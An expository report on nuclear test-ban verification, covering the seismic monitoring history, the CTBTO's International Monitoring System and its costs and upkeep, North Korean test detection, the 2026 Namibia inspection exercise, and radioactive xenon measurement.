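To calculate the yield, analysts can compare the measurements with those from an explosion of known size in similar rock. Distances and times both scale with the cube root of the yield, so the shock wave from an explosion with eight times the yield reaches twice the distance in twice the time. The analysts look for the yield that makes the scaled curve from the known explosion fit the cable data. They still need to know the properties of the rock near the bomb, but not those of the thousands of kilometres of rock between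 the test site and a distant seismometer.

The method requires a foreign team to work beside a nuclear weapon, and Lamb notes that it is more intrusive than seismic monitoring. It also works only if the host announces the test and allows time to drill and prepare the hole, so it cannot detect a secret explosion.

The two governments tried the method in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion, Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in East Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each host also took its own measurements, and seismic stations recorded both explosions. The governments officially gave the yields only as a range of 100 to 150 kilotons.

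The Soviet explosion let seismologists test formulas they had worked out beforehand. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) combined the magnitudes of its body and surface waves to estimate a yield of 113 kilotons, which was within the official range and well below the treaty limit. A single explosion is a limited test, because an estimate could fall within so wide a range partly by luck.

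The value of such an estimate depends on its margin of error. Seismologists expressed this as a factor: with an uncertainty factor of two, the true yield should lie between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. For an estimate of 113 kilotons, the ranges are:

| Uncertainty factor | Basis in the late 1980s | Likely range of yields |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The State Department's figure for Soviet tests, 1986 | 57 to 226 kilotons |
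| 1.5 | Most seismologists' view of what newer methods could achieve for Soviet tests | 75 to 170 kilotons |
| 1.3 | Seismic estimates for American tests in Nevada | 87 to 147 kilotons |

The whole range falls below 150 kilotons only in the last row. Seismologists expected to come close to that accuracy in Kazakhstan if they could calibrate their formulas with explosions of known yield there. CORRTEX could measure those yields, and seismic stations could then monitor later tests from a distance.

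Cheating would have been risky even if yield estimates could be off by a factor of two. A government that set off a 200-kiloton bomb could not know whether random error would make it look smaller or larger, and if it tested at that size repeatedly, at least one test would probably stand out. The extra accuracy from a cable in the ground therefore mattered less for deterrence than participants in the Washington debate suggested.

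The experiment led to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entering into force. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new verification protocol, which allowed on-site yield measurements at tests expected to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. The protocol saw little use because the Soviet Union had already conducted its last test in October 1990 and the United States stopped testing in September 1992.

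### The test of 1991

The Group of Scientific Experts held the main phase of its second test between 22 April and 9 June 1991. Thirty-four countries supplied data from 60 stations, 12 of them arrays, for 42 consecutive days. Canberra joined Moscow, Stockholm and Washington as the fourth data centre. The stations also sent waveforms, some over satellite links. The high-speed link between Moscow and Washington was not ready until a week after the start.

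According to preliminary results from the Conference on Disarmament (1991), more than 100 people worked in national data centres, which sent about 500 megabytes in all, or roughly 12 megabytes a day. The four international centres received about 65,000 detections of individual seismic waves and more than 80,000 sections of waveform. Fewer than 2% of messages had formatting errors.

The communications mostly worked, but turning the data into a reliable list of events was harder:

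- About 20% of the detections arrived after the deadline.
- The centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages, amounting to several hundred megabytes.
- They could not match more than half of the detections to any event.
- Final bulletins were due after seven days but were generally one or two days late, and a few were at least 15 days late.

The four centres also disagreed, even though they exchanged draft lists every day to reconcile their results. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four centres, and 60% had been reported by at least three, so two or more centres had missed the remaining 40%.

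The location of the stations again caused some of the trouble. About half were in or around Europe, where they recorded many quarry blasts and small mine collapses. Often only one station recorded such an event, so the centres could not locate it. Africa and South America had few stations. Stations on islands and coasts had more background noise, so they contributed far less than sensitive stations in the interior of continents.

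The group had also not yet studied how to tell an explosion from an earthquake with the network's data. Governments had asked it fifteen years earlier to consider measures to "detect and identify" seismic events, but it had concentrated on detecting and locating them, partly because its mandate was narrow. Identifying explosions was much closer to judging whether a state had broken a treaty, and governments wanted to do that themselves. The 1991 recordings at least gave scientists from all the participating countries a common set of data to start from.

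### One data centre, largely built by ARPA

For its third test, the group replaced the four centres with one, which removed the need to reconcile four event lists. The plan of August 1994 had 58 primary stations, which would send data continuously, and 93 auxiliary stations, which would supply recordings on request. Full-scale operation began on 1 January 1995. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement*, published in August 1996, reports 60 participating countries.

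The new centre, in Arlington, Virginia, grew out of an American research facility, the Center for Seismic Studies. According to the National Research Council, ARPA spent an increasing share of its seismic budget from 1983 on new arrays and on computers for this facility. Between 1991 and 1996, most of ARPA's remaining budget for test monitoring went to the prototype centre's computers, communications and software.

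The centre's computers detected and located events automatically, and analysts then corrected the results and published a reviewed bulletin. By the time the centre closed in February 2000, its bulletins had listed 99,212 events. The centre had also begun to process sound recordings from the ocean and the air, and measurements of radioactivity. It received data from over 200 stations and other facilities.

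Many of the data centre's staff were visiting scientists, some of whom later worked on the treaty's permanent system in Vienna. The software also moved to Vienna, in a series of releases that ended in early 2002. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, could therefore start with a working data centre, although most of the International Monitoring System's stations still had to be built or upgraded.

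Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the best developed of the treaty's four technologies, largely because of the group's work. He was not a neutral judge, but the transfer of the software supports his claim. The 20 years are a poor guide to how long the technical work needed, because the group usually met only twice a year and had no treaty deadline before 1994. Daley calls the group an imperfect model for joint testing before an AI agreement, partly because of its slow pace.

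### American research money in the 1990s

ARPA concentrated its funding on the data centre, which left less money for university seismologists. In 1990 Congress responded by taking money from ARPA to create a separate university programme under the Air Force. From 1993 to 1996 this programme awarded $3.3 million a year (roughly $7 million in 2024 prices). It issued 57 grants and contracts, which averaged about $230,000 each if they all date from those four years.

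The Air Force asked other scientists to review the proposals, while ARPA and the military centre that monitored foreign tests judged the proposals' relevance. Locating seismic events and telling explosions from earthquakes had the highest priority. But the programme had budget problems every year, and the National Research Council reports that many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

Their reluctance is understandable, because a doctoral student may need four or five years to finish a project, and a professor cannot safely hire one with money that might disappear after a year. Established seismologists could also apply for grants to study earthquakes or the Earth's interior. The programme was therefore most likely to lose the people with the best alternatives, and more money might not have brought them back without a longer commitment.

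Funding for related research was just as fragmented. In fiscal year 1995, an Air Force laboratory managed $11.3 million from seven sources for test-monitoring research. The largest source, the Department of Energy, had just begun to pay for outside research and almost stopped within two years.

The Department of Energy spread its $69.6 million test-ban research budget for fiscal year 1997 across four national laboratories. Satellites took most of it, and the rest went to these lines, in millions of dollars:

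| Research line | 1997 budget | In 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic methods | 11.6 | 22.7 |
| Automatic data processing | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Radioactive particles and gases | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Underwater sound | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Infrasound | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Statistics | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| On-site inspection | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total without satellites | 24.6 | 48 |

On-site inspection received the least, even though the United States had spent years demanding inspections in negotiations.

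The Pentagon combined its own programmes that year in a new Nuclear Treaty Program Office, with a budget of $29.1 million (about $57 million in 2024 prices). It allocated $20.3 million to developing the international data centre's systems and $8.8 million to outside research, including $7.1 million for seismology. Universities and some contractors had shared about $12 million for basic and applied research in each of the previous two years, so their support fell by roughly a quarter in the first budget year after the treaty opened for signature, while the work expanded from seismology to underwater sound, infrasound and radioactivity.

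## The International Monitoring System since 1996: construction, cost and upkeep

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty made the experimental seismic network permanent and added three other technologies. The treaty's protocol lists the 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories that form the International Monitoring System (IMS). The treaty is still not in force, but its signatories have installed 94% of the stations and receive data from them every day. The CTBTO, which builds and runs the system, has received about $3.1 billion for all its work since 1997.

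### Four kinds of station

The IMS has 170 seismic stations, close to the 160 to 170 land posts that Britain proposed in Geneva in 1958. Fifty primary stations send data continuously. The other 120, called auxiliary stations, send recordings when the data centre in Vienna requests them.

Sound travels so far in the ocean that 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover it. Six use underwater microphones cabled to shore, and five use seismometers on coasts or islands, where sound from the ocean shakes the ground. Sixty infrasound stations measure tiny changes in air pressure. Eighty radionuclide stations draw air through filters to catch radioactive particles, and 40 of them should also have noble gas systems to measure xenon. The laboratories analyse samples from the radionuclide stations.

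The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of stations at the end of 2025. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives the 2024 figure for data availability, the share of expected data that certified stations delivered. Certified stations have met the CTBTO's technical requirements.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified | Installed, not yet certified | Data availability, 2024 |
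|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 95.5% (particles) |
| Total | 321 | 293 | 8 | – |

The number of certified stations overstates how much of the network is working at any moment. At 87.8% availability, the data missing from the 45 certified primary seismic stations equal a full year's output from five or six of them.

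### How the data become a bulletin

The stations send their data to Vienna over a closed network of satellite, cellular, internet and land links. In 2025 this network carried about 36 gigabytes a day, including the results sent from Vienna to governments. That is about 3,000 times the daily volume in the Geneva group's 1991 test.

The International Data Centre in Vienna works much like its prototype in Virginia. Computers produce a list of events, which analysts correct and publish as the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

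Matching signals to events was one of the hardest parts of the 1991 test. In 2025 a committee of experts from the signatory states approved a new program, NET-VISA, to produce the list of events from which analysts start. NET-VISA uses records of past events to calculate how likely each station would be to detect a possible event. It then searches for the set of events that best explains all the recordings. If a sensitive station near a supposed event recorded nothing, that counts as evidence against the event.

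Radioactivity takes longer to interpret because the wind has to carry it to a station. When a filter catches something unusual, the data centre uses weather records to calculate where the air could have come from. Governments can compare that region with the locations of recent seismic events.

The data centre supplies measurements and analysis but leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The Geneva group had worked under the same division between monitoring and verification.

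### The North Korean test of September 2017

North Korea carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test on 3 September 2017, under a mountain in the north-east of the country. The primary station at Wonju, South Korea, is about 440 kilometres from the test site. P-waves travel through the top of the Earth's mantle at about eight kilometres a second, so the first signal would have reached Wonju in about a minute. P-waves take about 20 minutes to reach the far side of the planet.

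The stations send their recordings to Vienna in near real time, and the CTBTO shares them with the signatory states. The CTBTO says that within hours of a suspected explosion, these states receive an estimate of its time, location, depth and magnitude. Reviewed results follow after analysts check the signals and add any that the computers missed or that arrived from auxiliary stations.

The data centre calculated a body-wave magnitude of 6.07 for the 2017 test. It used 189 detections, some presumably from the same station, since the whole network has only 170 seismic sites. It expressed the uncertainty in the location as an ellipse on the map that should contain the true position with a stated probability. The ellipse covered 109 square kilometres, the same as a circle with a radius of about six kilometres.

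North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, was located less precisely than the 2017 test because the explosion was smaller and the network was less complete. Its magnitude was 4.08, so the ground moved only about a hundredth as much as in 2017. The data centre had 22 detections, and its ellipse covered 880 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 17 kilometres. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors could have covered either ellipse, but in 2006 they would have had to search about eight times as much land.

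The magnitude of the 2017 test gives only an estimate of its yield. The formula for East Kazakhstan would give about 145 kilotons, but no one has calibrated it against an explosion of known size at the Korean site. The test also left a long series of small tremors, and the data centre had analysed more than 50 of them by late 2023.

### Who may see the data

Every state that has signed the treaty may receive the raw data and the results, whether or not it has ratified, but it needs an account and people who know how to use the data. In August 2025, about 2,000 authorised users from 153 states had access, while 34 signatories had no access.

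A government without its own analysts has to rely on another state's interpretation of the data. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states to set up or reopen national data centres, and it supplies computers, training and free software. Somalia and Latvia joined this group in 2025.

The public has much less access. Researchers can get selected data for free under a contract with the CTBTO, but at the end of 2025 only 28 contracts were active, covering 60 users in 13 countries. Independent seismologists usually examine suspected tests with data from other networks, which include many more seismic stations than the IMS.

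### What the system has cost

The CTBTO's background document, written for a conference in September 2025, puts its total budgetary resources from 1997 to 2025 at $3,145.76 million. About 80% of this, or $2.5 billion, went to verification. That share includes $557.57 million for installing and upgrading stations. The 2025 budget was $139.31 million. These are all nominal sums, from which the following averages can be calculated:

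| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total resources per year | $3,145.76 million ÷ 29 years | $108.5 million |
| Capital cost per planned facility | $557.57 million ÷ 337 facilities | $1.65 million |
| Capital cost per installed station | $557.57 million ÷ 301 stations | $1.85 million |
| Other verification spending per dollar of capital | ($2,516.6 million − $557.57 million) ÷ $557.57 million | $3.51 |

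The last row is probably the most useful for anyone planning a similar system, because a budget based only on the price of the instruments would have been much too small. Station equipment accounted for less than a quarter of verification spending. The rest went to running the stations and the data centre, maintaining communications and preparing for inspections.

The budget has grown steadily, and in 2025 it was well above the annual average of $108.5 million. That average also combines dollars from different years without adjusting for inflation. If the CTBTO had spent the same amount every year, the total would be about $4.5 billion in 2024 dollars, adjusted using US consumer prices. The true figure is probably a little lower because the early budgets were smaller. It is still about twice what the US government spent on seismology before 1970, also in 2024 dollars.

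Exchange rates also complicate the total, because member states pay partly in dollars and partly in euros. The $3,145.76 million consists of $1,772.95 million and €1,175.13 million, with all the euros converted at the July 2025 rate. This total is not directly comparable with the 2025 budget of $139.31 million, which the CTBTO calculated by counting one euro as one dollar. At the July 2025 rate, that budget would be about $149 million.

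The capital cost per station is even harder to interpret. A seismometer in an existing vault is much cheaper than underwater microphones at the end of a long cable, which need a ship to install and repair them. The $557.57 million also covers upgrades to older stations as well as initial construction. But the CTBTO did not have to pay for all the original equipment. For example, NORSAR, the Norwegian array that the United States helped to build after 1968, is now a primary station.

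Host states also pay costs that do not appear in the total. Under the treaty, they pay to operate, maintain and physically secure the 120 auxiliary stations, while the CTBTO pays only to authenticate the data and send them to Vienna. Governments have also donated software, equipment and their experts' time, and the European Union has given the CTBTO substantial grants. Nobody appears to have published a figure for everything states have spent, but it would be considerably higher than $3.1 billion.

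Even so, the stations cost far less than American officials once expected. The Pentagon's disputed 1960 estimate was at least $48 million, in 1960 dollars, for each control post in the Soviet Union. The IMS is cheaper partly because host countries let the CTBTO use local operators, roads and power supplies, and because many stations need only occasional visits.

### The stations still missing

The CTBTO's secretariat started work in March 1997. By 30 June 2025, it had installed 301 of the 321 stations and certified 292. It certified one more by the end of the year, an infrasound station in China. It certified two stations in the two and a half years from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, certifying the remaining 28 would take about 35 years.

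That forecast is unrealistic because political decisions hold up many of the missing stations, and one agreement can allow several to go ahead at once. At the end of 2025, two stations were under construction, the CTBTO was negotiating initial contracts for five, and work on 13 had not started. The treaty lists sites in Pakistan, for example, which has not signed it. The CTBTO cannot build a station without the host's consent, and it cannot simply move the station to a more willing country because the treaty names the locations.

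A host that agrees in principle may still lack the necessary legal arrangements. The CTBTO tries to sign a facility agreement with each of the 89 host countries. The agreement exempts its equipment from taxes and customs duties and sets rules for maintenance and upgrades. By the end of 2025, only 50 had signed one, and 42 of these agreements were in force. Without an agreement, a replacement part can get stuck at customs while the station sends no data. Even short delays add up because the CTBTO handles so many shipments (381 in 2025).

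Geography causes other delays. Many stations are on small islands, in polar regions or in deserts, and some can be reached only at certain times of the year. When an undersea cable broke at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, the CTBTO had to find a suitable ship and order a new section of cable. It planned the repair for 2026.

Some host countries also struggle to afford the upkeep of their auxiliary stations. At the end of 2025, seven of the eight stations that the CTBTO had installed but not certified were auxiliary. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped developing countries with repairs. Two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan started working again in 2025, and the CTBTO bought new equipment for stations in Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. Leaving these costs with the hosts reduced the central budget but made the network depend on the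 finances of its poorest members.

### Replacing worn-out equipment

The CTBTO began building stations in the late 1990s, so much of the equipment is now old. Engineers have kept some of it running beyond its planned life. But spare parts are getting harder to find, and the CTBTO has warned that it cannot keep using equipment past its useful life.

In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 replacement projects at certified stations and completed 13 of them. A major change can affect a station's sensitivity, so the CTBTO has to check again that the station meets the requirements. The same year, it made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working or were at risk of doing so.

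In 2023 the secretariat proposed replacing equipment in two stages. The first covered urgent needs in 2024 and 2025. For the second, it estimated the age and expected life of the equipment at each station and gave governments several options with their costs. It plans to update this strategy every six years.

If the network needed to replace $557.57 million of equipment every 20 years, this would cost about $28 million a year before inflation, compared with the $23.5 million that the CTBTO spent from its capital fund in 2025. The estimate is crude, because buildings and boreholes last longer than electronics and the $557.57 million already includes some upgrades. Even so, it shows that a finished network would still need almost as much capital each year as one under construction.

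Despite this need, member states decided to keep the budget at $139.31 million in 2026 and not to increase it in 2027. With inflation of 2.5% a year, a two-year freeze would cut its purchasing power by almost 5%. However, they let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023, and $9.9 million of the retained money went to maintaining and replacing stations.

Instrument makers and their customers usually plan for replacement from the start. For the International Monitoring System, governments first agreed to build the network, then had to negotiate again about keeping it. A new station is also easier to celebrate than new cables at a working one. In an August 2026 commentary, *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future*, CTBTO head Robert Floyd appealed for steady funding (Floyd, 2026). He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the age of the equipment supports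 his case.

### A temporary organisation that has lasted thirty years

The treaty requires a working verification system on the day it enters into force, so in November 1996 the signatory states set up a Preparatory Commission. It is commonly called the CTBTO, although the permanent organisation of that name does not yet exist. The Commission may operate the stations "provisionally" to test them, which allows it to monitor the world continuously even though the treaty is not in force.

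All signatory states belong to the Commission, which approves the budget and sets policy. One working group deals with administration and money, and another with verification. The secretariat had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, of whom 103 worked in the data centre division, 78 in the division that runs the stations and 33 on inspections.

Most of the CTBTO's money comes from assessed contributions, according to *The Organization*, a page on its website. The Commission divides these annual payments among its members under an agreed formula, so the network does not have to rely on voluntary donations each time it needs money. This partly solves the free-rider problem, because states that benefit from the monitoring have agreed to share its cost.

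The Commission cannot make its members pay on time. By the end of 2025 it had collected 84.3% of that year's contributions in dollars and 83.5% of those in euros, down from 95.4% and 93.4% a year earlier. If contributions were meant to cover the whole budget, about $13 million and €9.5 million were missing. Only 104 of the 187 members had paid in full. Some of the rest may have paid later, but the Commission has salaries and suppliers to pay in the meantime.

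The monitoring system operates provisionally because the treaty is not in force. Governments can use the monitoring data now, but they cannot demand an inspection or use the treaty's formal process for clarifying a suspicious event. The CTBTO has to negotiate access to stations country by country, and any member can reconsider its support without breaking a treaty that is in force.

Russia tested this arrangement in November 2023, when it withdrew its ratification of the treaty. Its government said it wanted to match the United States, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory, kept its stations running, and completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023. Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026 that all 32 were sending data to Vienna.

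Russia's behaviour suggests that the data are useful enough for a government to stay in the system even after stepping back from the treaty. A country that stopped sending data might lose access to recordings from hundreds of stations abroad. But Russia and the United States have their own large monitoring networks, so they could manage without the IMS more easily than most other members.

### Talk of new tests

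The system will face a harder political problem if a major power tests again. On 30 October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The United States also accused China of testing in secret, which China denied.

Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*, reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, promised "adequate and proportionate" countermeasures if the United States or another country carried out a nuclear test. Ulyanov also thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. In his November interview, Floyd said the testing moratorium was still in place but warned that one test could set off others.

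Part of this dispute concerns activities that the IMS was never meant to detect. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but the IMS was designed to detect explosions of one kiloton anywhere in the world. Floyd now puts the threshold at half a kiloton (500 tonnes of TNT), about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He expects it to fall further but accepts that the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

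The 500-tonne figure is a worldwide threshold, so the network can detect smaller explosions in areas with many nearby stations. The figure also assumes that the tester has not muffled the explosion in a large cavity, as the United States did in the 1966 Sterling test. NORSAR has developed threshold monitoring, which estimates the largest event that could have occurred at a given place and time without the network detecting it. This can limit how large an alleged explosion could have been, but it cannot disprove an allegation of a very small one.

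Governments also disagree about experiments below the threshold. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States considers this legal. Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, questioned whether such experiments were compatible with the treaty at the CTBTO's November 2026 session. Iran is in a dispute with the United States and, like the United States, has not ratified the treaty. But a foreign government cannot use seismic data to check that an experiment stayed subcritical, so it has to rely on the host's word or some form of access.

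### Tsunamis, whales and other civil uses

Most of what the stations record is unrelated to nuclear weapons. The CTBTO sends data in near real time to tsunami warning centres, which need to know quickly where an undersea earthquake happened and how large it was. Cuba and Peru signed agreements to receive these data in 2025, bringing the number of participating countries to 22.

Radionuclide stations can track fallout from a nuclear accident. Scientists have used recordings from the underwater microphones to study whales, and data from the infrasound stations to study the atmosphere. They have also used the network's data to study climate change and predict the timing of monsoon rains.

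These uses give governments that are not worried about nuclear tests a reason to host a station. They also create a group of scientists who notice when an instrument fails or gives odd readings. But they bring in little money for the system. The CTBTO provides the data free of charge, and tsunami centres can get most of their seismic data elsewhere. A government that wanted only tsunami warnings would also have no reason to fund the 80 radionuclide stations.

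### The inspection exercise in Namibia

Seismic data can show governments where to look, but governments may need inspectors to establish what happened. Once the treaty is in force, any party will be able to request an inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council will have to approve. This rule resolves the dispute of 1958, when the Soviet Union wanted each member of the control commission to have a veto.

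Inspectors would start from the seismic location and narrow down the search. They could fly over the area to look for disturbed ground, then install portable seismometers to record small aftershocks. Measurements of the ground's electrical conductivity can reveal cavities and changes in groundwater. Radiation detectors and gas samples can provide evidence that an explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO is also developing equipment to measure argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. This equipment was still being designed at the end of 2025.

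The CTBTO has never carried out a real inspection, but it has trained about 240 "surrogate inspectors" from member states and its own staff, and it held large practice exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It planned a third for Sri Lanka in 2025, but Sri Lanka withdrew in February of that year. The CTBTO turned to Namibia, which had offered to host an exercise in 2022, and postponed the event by a year.

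The exercise began on 10 October 2026 in the Erongo region, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The CTBTO shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia and set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. About 250 people from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians. At the planning stage, Summers and Bramnik had expected 200 (*On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*).

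A separate team had written the scenario and hidden evidence in the desert, without using any nuclear material. Three groups of participants played the inspectors, the government under inspection and the states that had requested the visit. The search area covered about 900 square kilometres, almost the largest that the treaty allows. Its size was realistic, since the uncertainty ellipse for North Korea's 2006 test was about as large.

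The exercise was due to end on 20 November. It was still running when Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) appeared on 5 November, and Floyd discussed it as work in progress later that month. External evaluators were there to judge how well the teams performed. The previous exercise, a smaller rehearsal in Hungary in 2024, suggests that their findings will matter, because the CTBTO had to address problems with logistics, communications, safety and inspection techniques afterwards.

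Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, put the exercise's cost at 150 million Namibian dollars. That is roughly $9 million at 17 Namibian dollars to the US dollar, or about 6% of the CTBTO's budget for the year. This newspaper figure may leave out the salaries of experts whose governments sent them, the equipment that states donated and years of preparation. Canada alone supplied two gamma-ray imagers, training and help with shipping.

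At that price, a large exercise costs about as much as the capital for five average monitoring stations. The CTBTO has held one only every six to twelve years, and many of the people who took part in Jordan will no longer be involved by the time of the Namibia exercise. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025) quotes Floyd as saying that final confirmation of a test "must still come from what is found on the ground". For now, inspectors can only practise finding that confirmation, because the treaty cannot take effect until nine more governments ratify it.

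## Radioactive xenon detectors: equipment made for one customer

On 3 September 1949, a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. Chemists found that the dust contained fresh fission products, the fragments left when uranium or plutonium atoms split. They concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb a few days earlier. The IMS's radionuclide stations still collect particles on filters.

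Filters are much less useful for underground tests, because rock usually traps the dust. Noble gases hardly react with anything, so some of the gas may escape through cracks. Auer, Kumberg and colleagues explain in *Ten Years of Development of Equipment for Measurement of Atmospheric Radioactive Xenon* why monitors look for xenon. Six or seven of every 100 fissions in a bomb lead to an atom of xenon-133, and only radioactive decay removes it from the air. Ordinary air contains very little of it. In places such as central Europe, the level is typically about one millibecquerel per cubic metre, which means one decay every 1,000 seconds. Krypton-85 also escapes, but fission produces about a twentieth as much of it, and the air already contains over a thousand times more krypton-85 than xenon-133, measured by radioactivity.

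### From air to a measurement

A cubic metre of air contains 0.087 cubic centimetres of xenon, nearly all of it stable. A noble gas system has to extract this xenon from many cubic metres of air before it can look for the radioactive part:

1. A pump pushes air through activated charcoal, which holds xenon more strongly than oxygen or nitrogen. Some designs cool the charcoal to below −100°C so that it holds more.
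2. The system heats the charcoal to 250–300°C and flushes out the xenon with helium or nitrogen.
3. Further traps remove water, carbon dioxide and radon. Radon is a natural radioactive gas, and air near the ground typically contains about 10,000 times more of it than the lowest level of xenon-133 that an IMS system must detect. The traps reduce it by a factor of about 100,000.
4. The system measures the volume of stable xenon, which shows how much air the sample came from. It then counts the sample's radioactive decays for several hours.

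The detectors measure tiny amounts of radioactive xenon. *Xenon International*, a conference poster by Hayes, Howard and colleagues, describes an American system that collects 2.5 cubic centimetres of xenon every six hours. Air contains about 0.087 cubic centimetres of xenon per cubic metre, so this is the amount in 28.7 cubic metres of air. If that air contained xenon-133 at the system's detection limit of 0.15 millibecquerels per cubic metre, about 190 atoms would decay during the 12-hour count.

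To find so few decays, most systems use coincidence counting. A decaying xenon atom usually emits an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray at almost the same moment. The system counts only these pairs, which excludes most background radiation. In older designs, the gas sits in a plastic tube that absorbs some of it, so about 5% of one sample's signal can carry over into the next. The system has to measure this residue before each new sample and subtract it.

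The first French system used a germanium detector instead. It measures the energy of gamma rays very precisely, and its aluminium sample container does not absorb xenon. But two of the four isotopes that monitors look for emit few gamma rays. The French system needed about 600 millibecquerels of xenon-131m to detect it, while the best coincidence systems needed less than 10.

### How quickly the evidence fades

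The four isotopes decay at very different rates. The fraction left after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T), where T is the half-life. For xenon-133 after 14 days, t/T is 14 ÷ 5.24 = 2.67, and one half to the power of 2.67 is 0.157, so about 16% remains. The same calculation for all four gives:

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 3 days | Left after 7 days | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | 0.4% | 0.0003% | Practically none |
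| Xenon-133m | 2.19 days | 39% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.24 days | 67% | 40% | 16% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 84% | 66% | 44% |

The table is simplified, because radioactive iodine from the explosion keeps decaying into xenon for some days. An "m" marks a nucleus with extra energy that it later releases.

The wind also dilutes the gas. Auer and colleagues estimate that a one-kiloton underground explosion could release about 10¹⁴ becquerels of xenon-133, assuming the gas escapes from the ground. Within 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance between stations, dilution would reduce this to between 1 becquerel and 0.1 millibecquerels per cubic metre. The IMS requires its systems to detect one millibecquerel per cubic metre, which covers all but the lowest concentrations in this range.

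Analysts can trace xenon back through weather records more accurately if they know when it reached the station. IMS systems therefore collect each sample for 24 hours or less. A weekly sample would force analysts to consider seven days of changing winds and would average a short peak with days of cleaner air.

Two weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the CTBTO detected xenon at Yellowknife in northern Canada, about 7,000 kilometres from the test site, as its wind models had predicted. By then about 84% of the original xenon-133 had decayed. The explosion was so small that sceptics wondered whether it had been nuclear. Several groups detected xenon, which Auer and colleagues consider the most convincing evidence that it was.

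After North Korea's larger test in 2009, the stations found no xenon, probably because the rock around the explosion had held the gas in. Xenon detection can therefore confirm a nuclear test but cannot rule one out. According to the CTBTO, the seismic evidence from 2009 alone would still have justified an on-site inspection if the treaty had been in force. Stations detected xenon again after the 2013 test.

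### Xenon from reactors and medicine

Nuclear reactors also release xenon. In a long-running reactor, the short-lived isotopes decay as fast as they form, while the longer-lived ones continue to build up. An explosion produces its fission products all at once, so fresh debris contains relatively more of the short-lived isotopes. For years, scientists thought a high ratio of xenon-135 or xenon-133m to xenon-133 could only come from an explosion.

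Measurements in the German city of Freiburg in 2000 showed that this was wrong. Scientists found almost ten times as much xenon-135 as xenon-133 in ordinary city air, and other ratios were consistent with a power reactor starting up. The ratios also change with time. By the figures in the table, the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 falls to about a thirteenth of its original value in two weeks, so analysts need to know when the suspected explosion happened, which they usually learn from seismic data.

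Auer and colleagues recommend measuring more than two xenon isotopes and comparing the result with what the station normally records. Measuring that many is often impossible because too few are present at detectable levels. At Schauinsland, a mountain station near Freiburg, only 10 of 995 samples from 2004 to 2008 contained measurable amounts of all four isotopes.

Medical-isotope plants make the problem worse. Doctors use technetium-99m in about 40 million procedures a year, according to ANSTO, Australia's nuclear research organisation. Producers usually make molybdenum-99, which decays into technetium-99m, by irradiating uranium, and this also creates radioactive xenon. Because they irradiate the uranium for days rather than years, the xenon can resemble that from a nuclear explosion more closely than xenon from a power reactor does.

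Brander, Baur and colleagues (2022) found radioactive xenon in 473 of 719 samples taken at Schauinsland between July 2021 and January 2022, so an alarm triggered by any trace of it would have been useless there.

The treaty does not limit emissions from medical isotope plants, so the CTBTO depends on the producers' cooperation. The United States funded a project with producers to reduce the effect of their emissions, according to the CTBTO's *Voluntary Contribution by the United States*. ANSTO has joined foreign organisations in studying how much xenon the plants release and when. If analysts know the time and size of a release, they can calculate where the wind would have carried it and check whether it explains a reading. But the producers gain little from this work, and they cannot eliminate the emissions.

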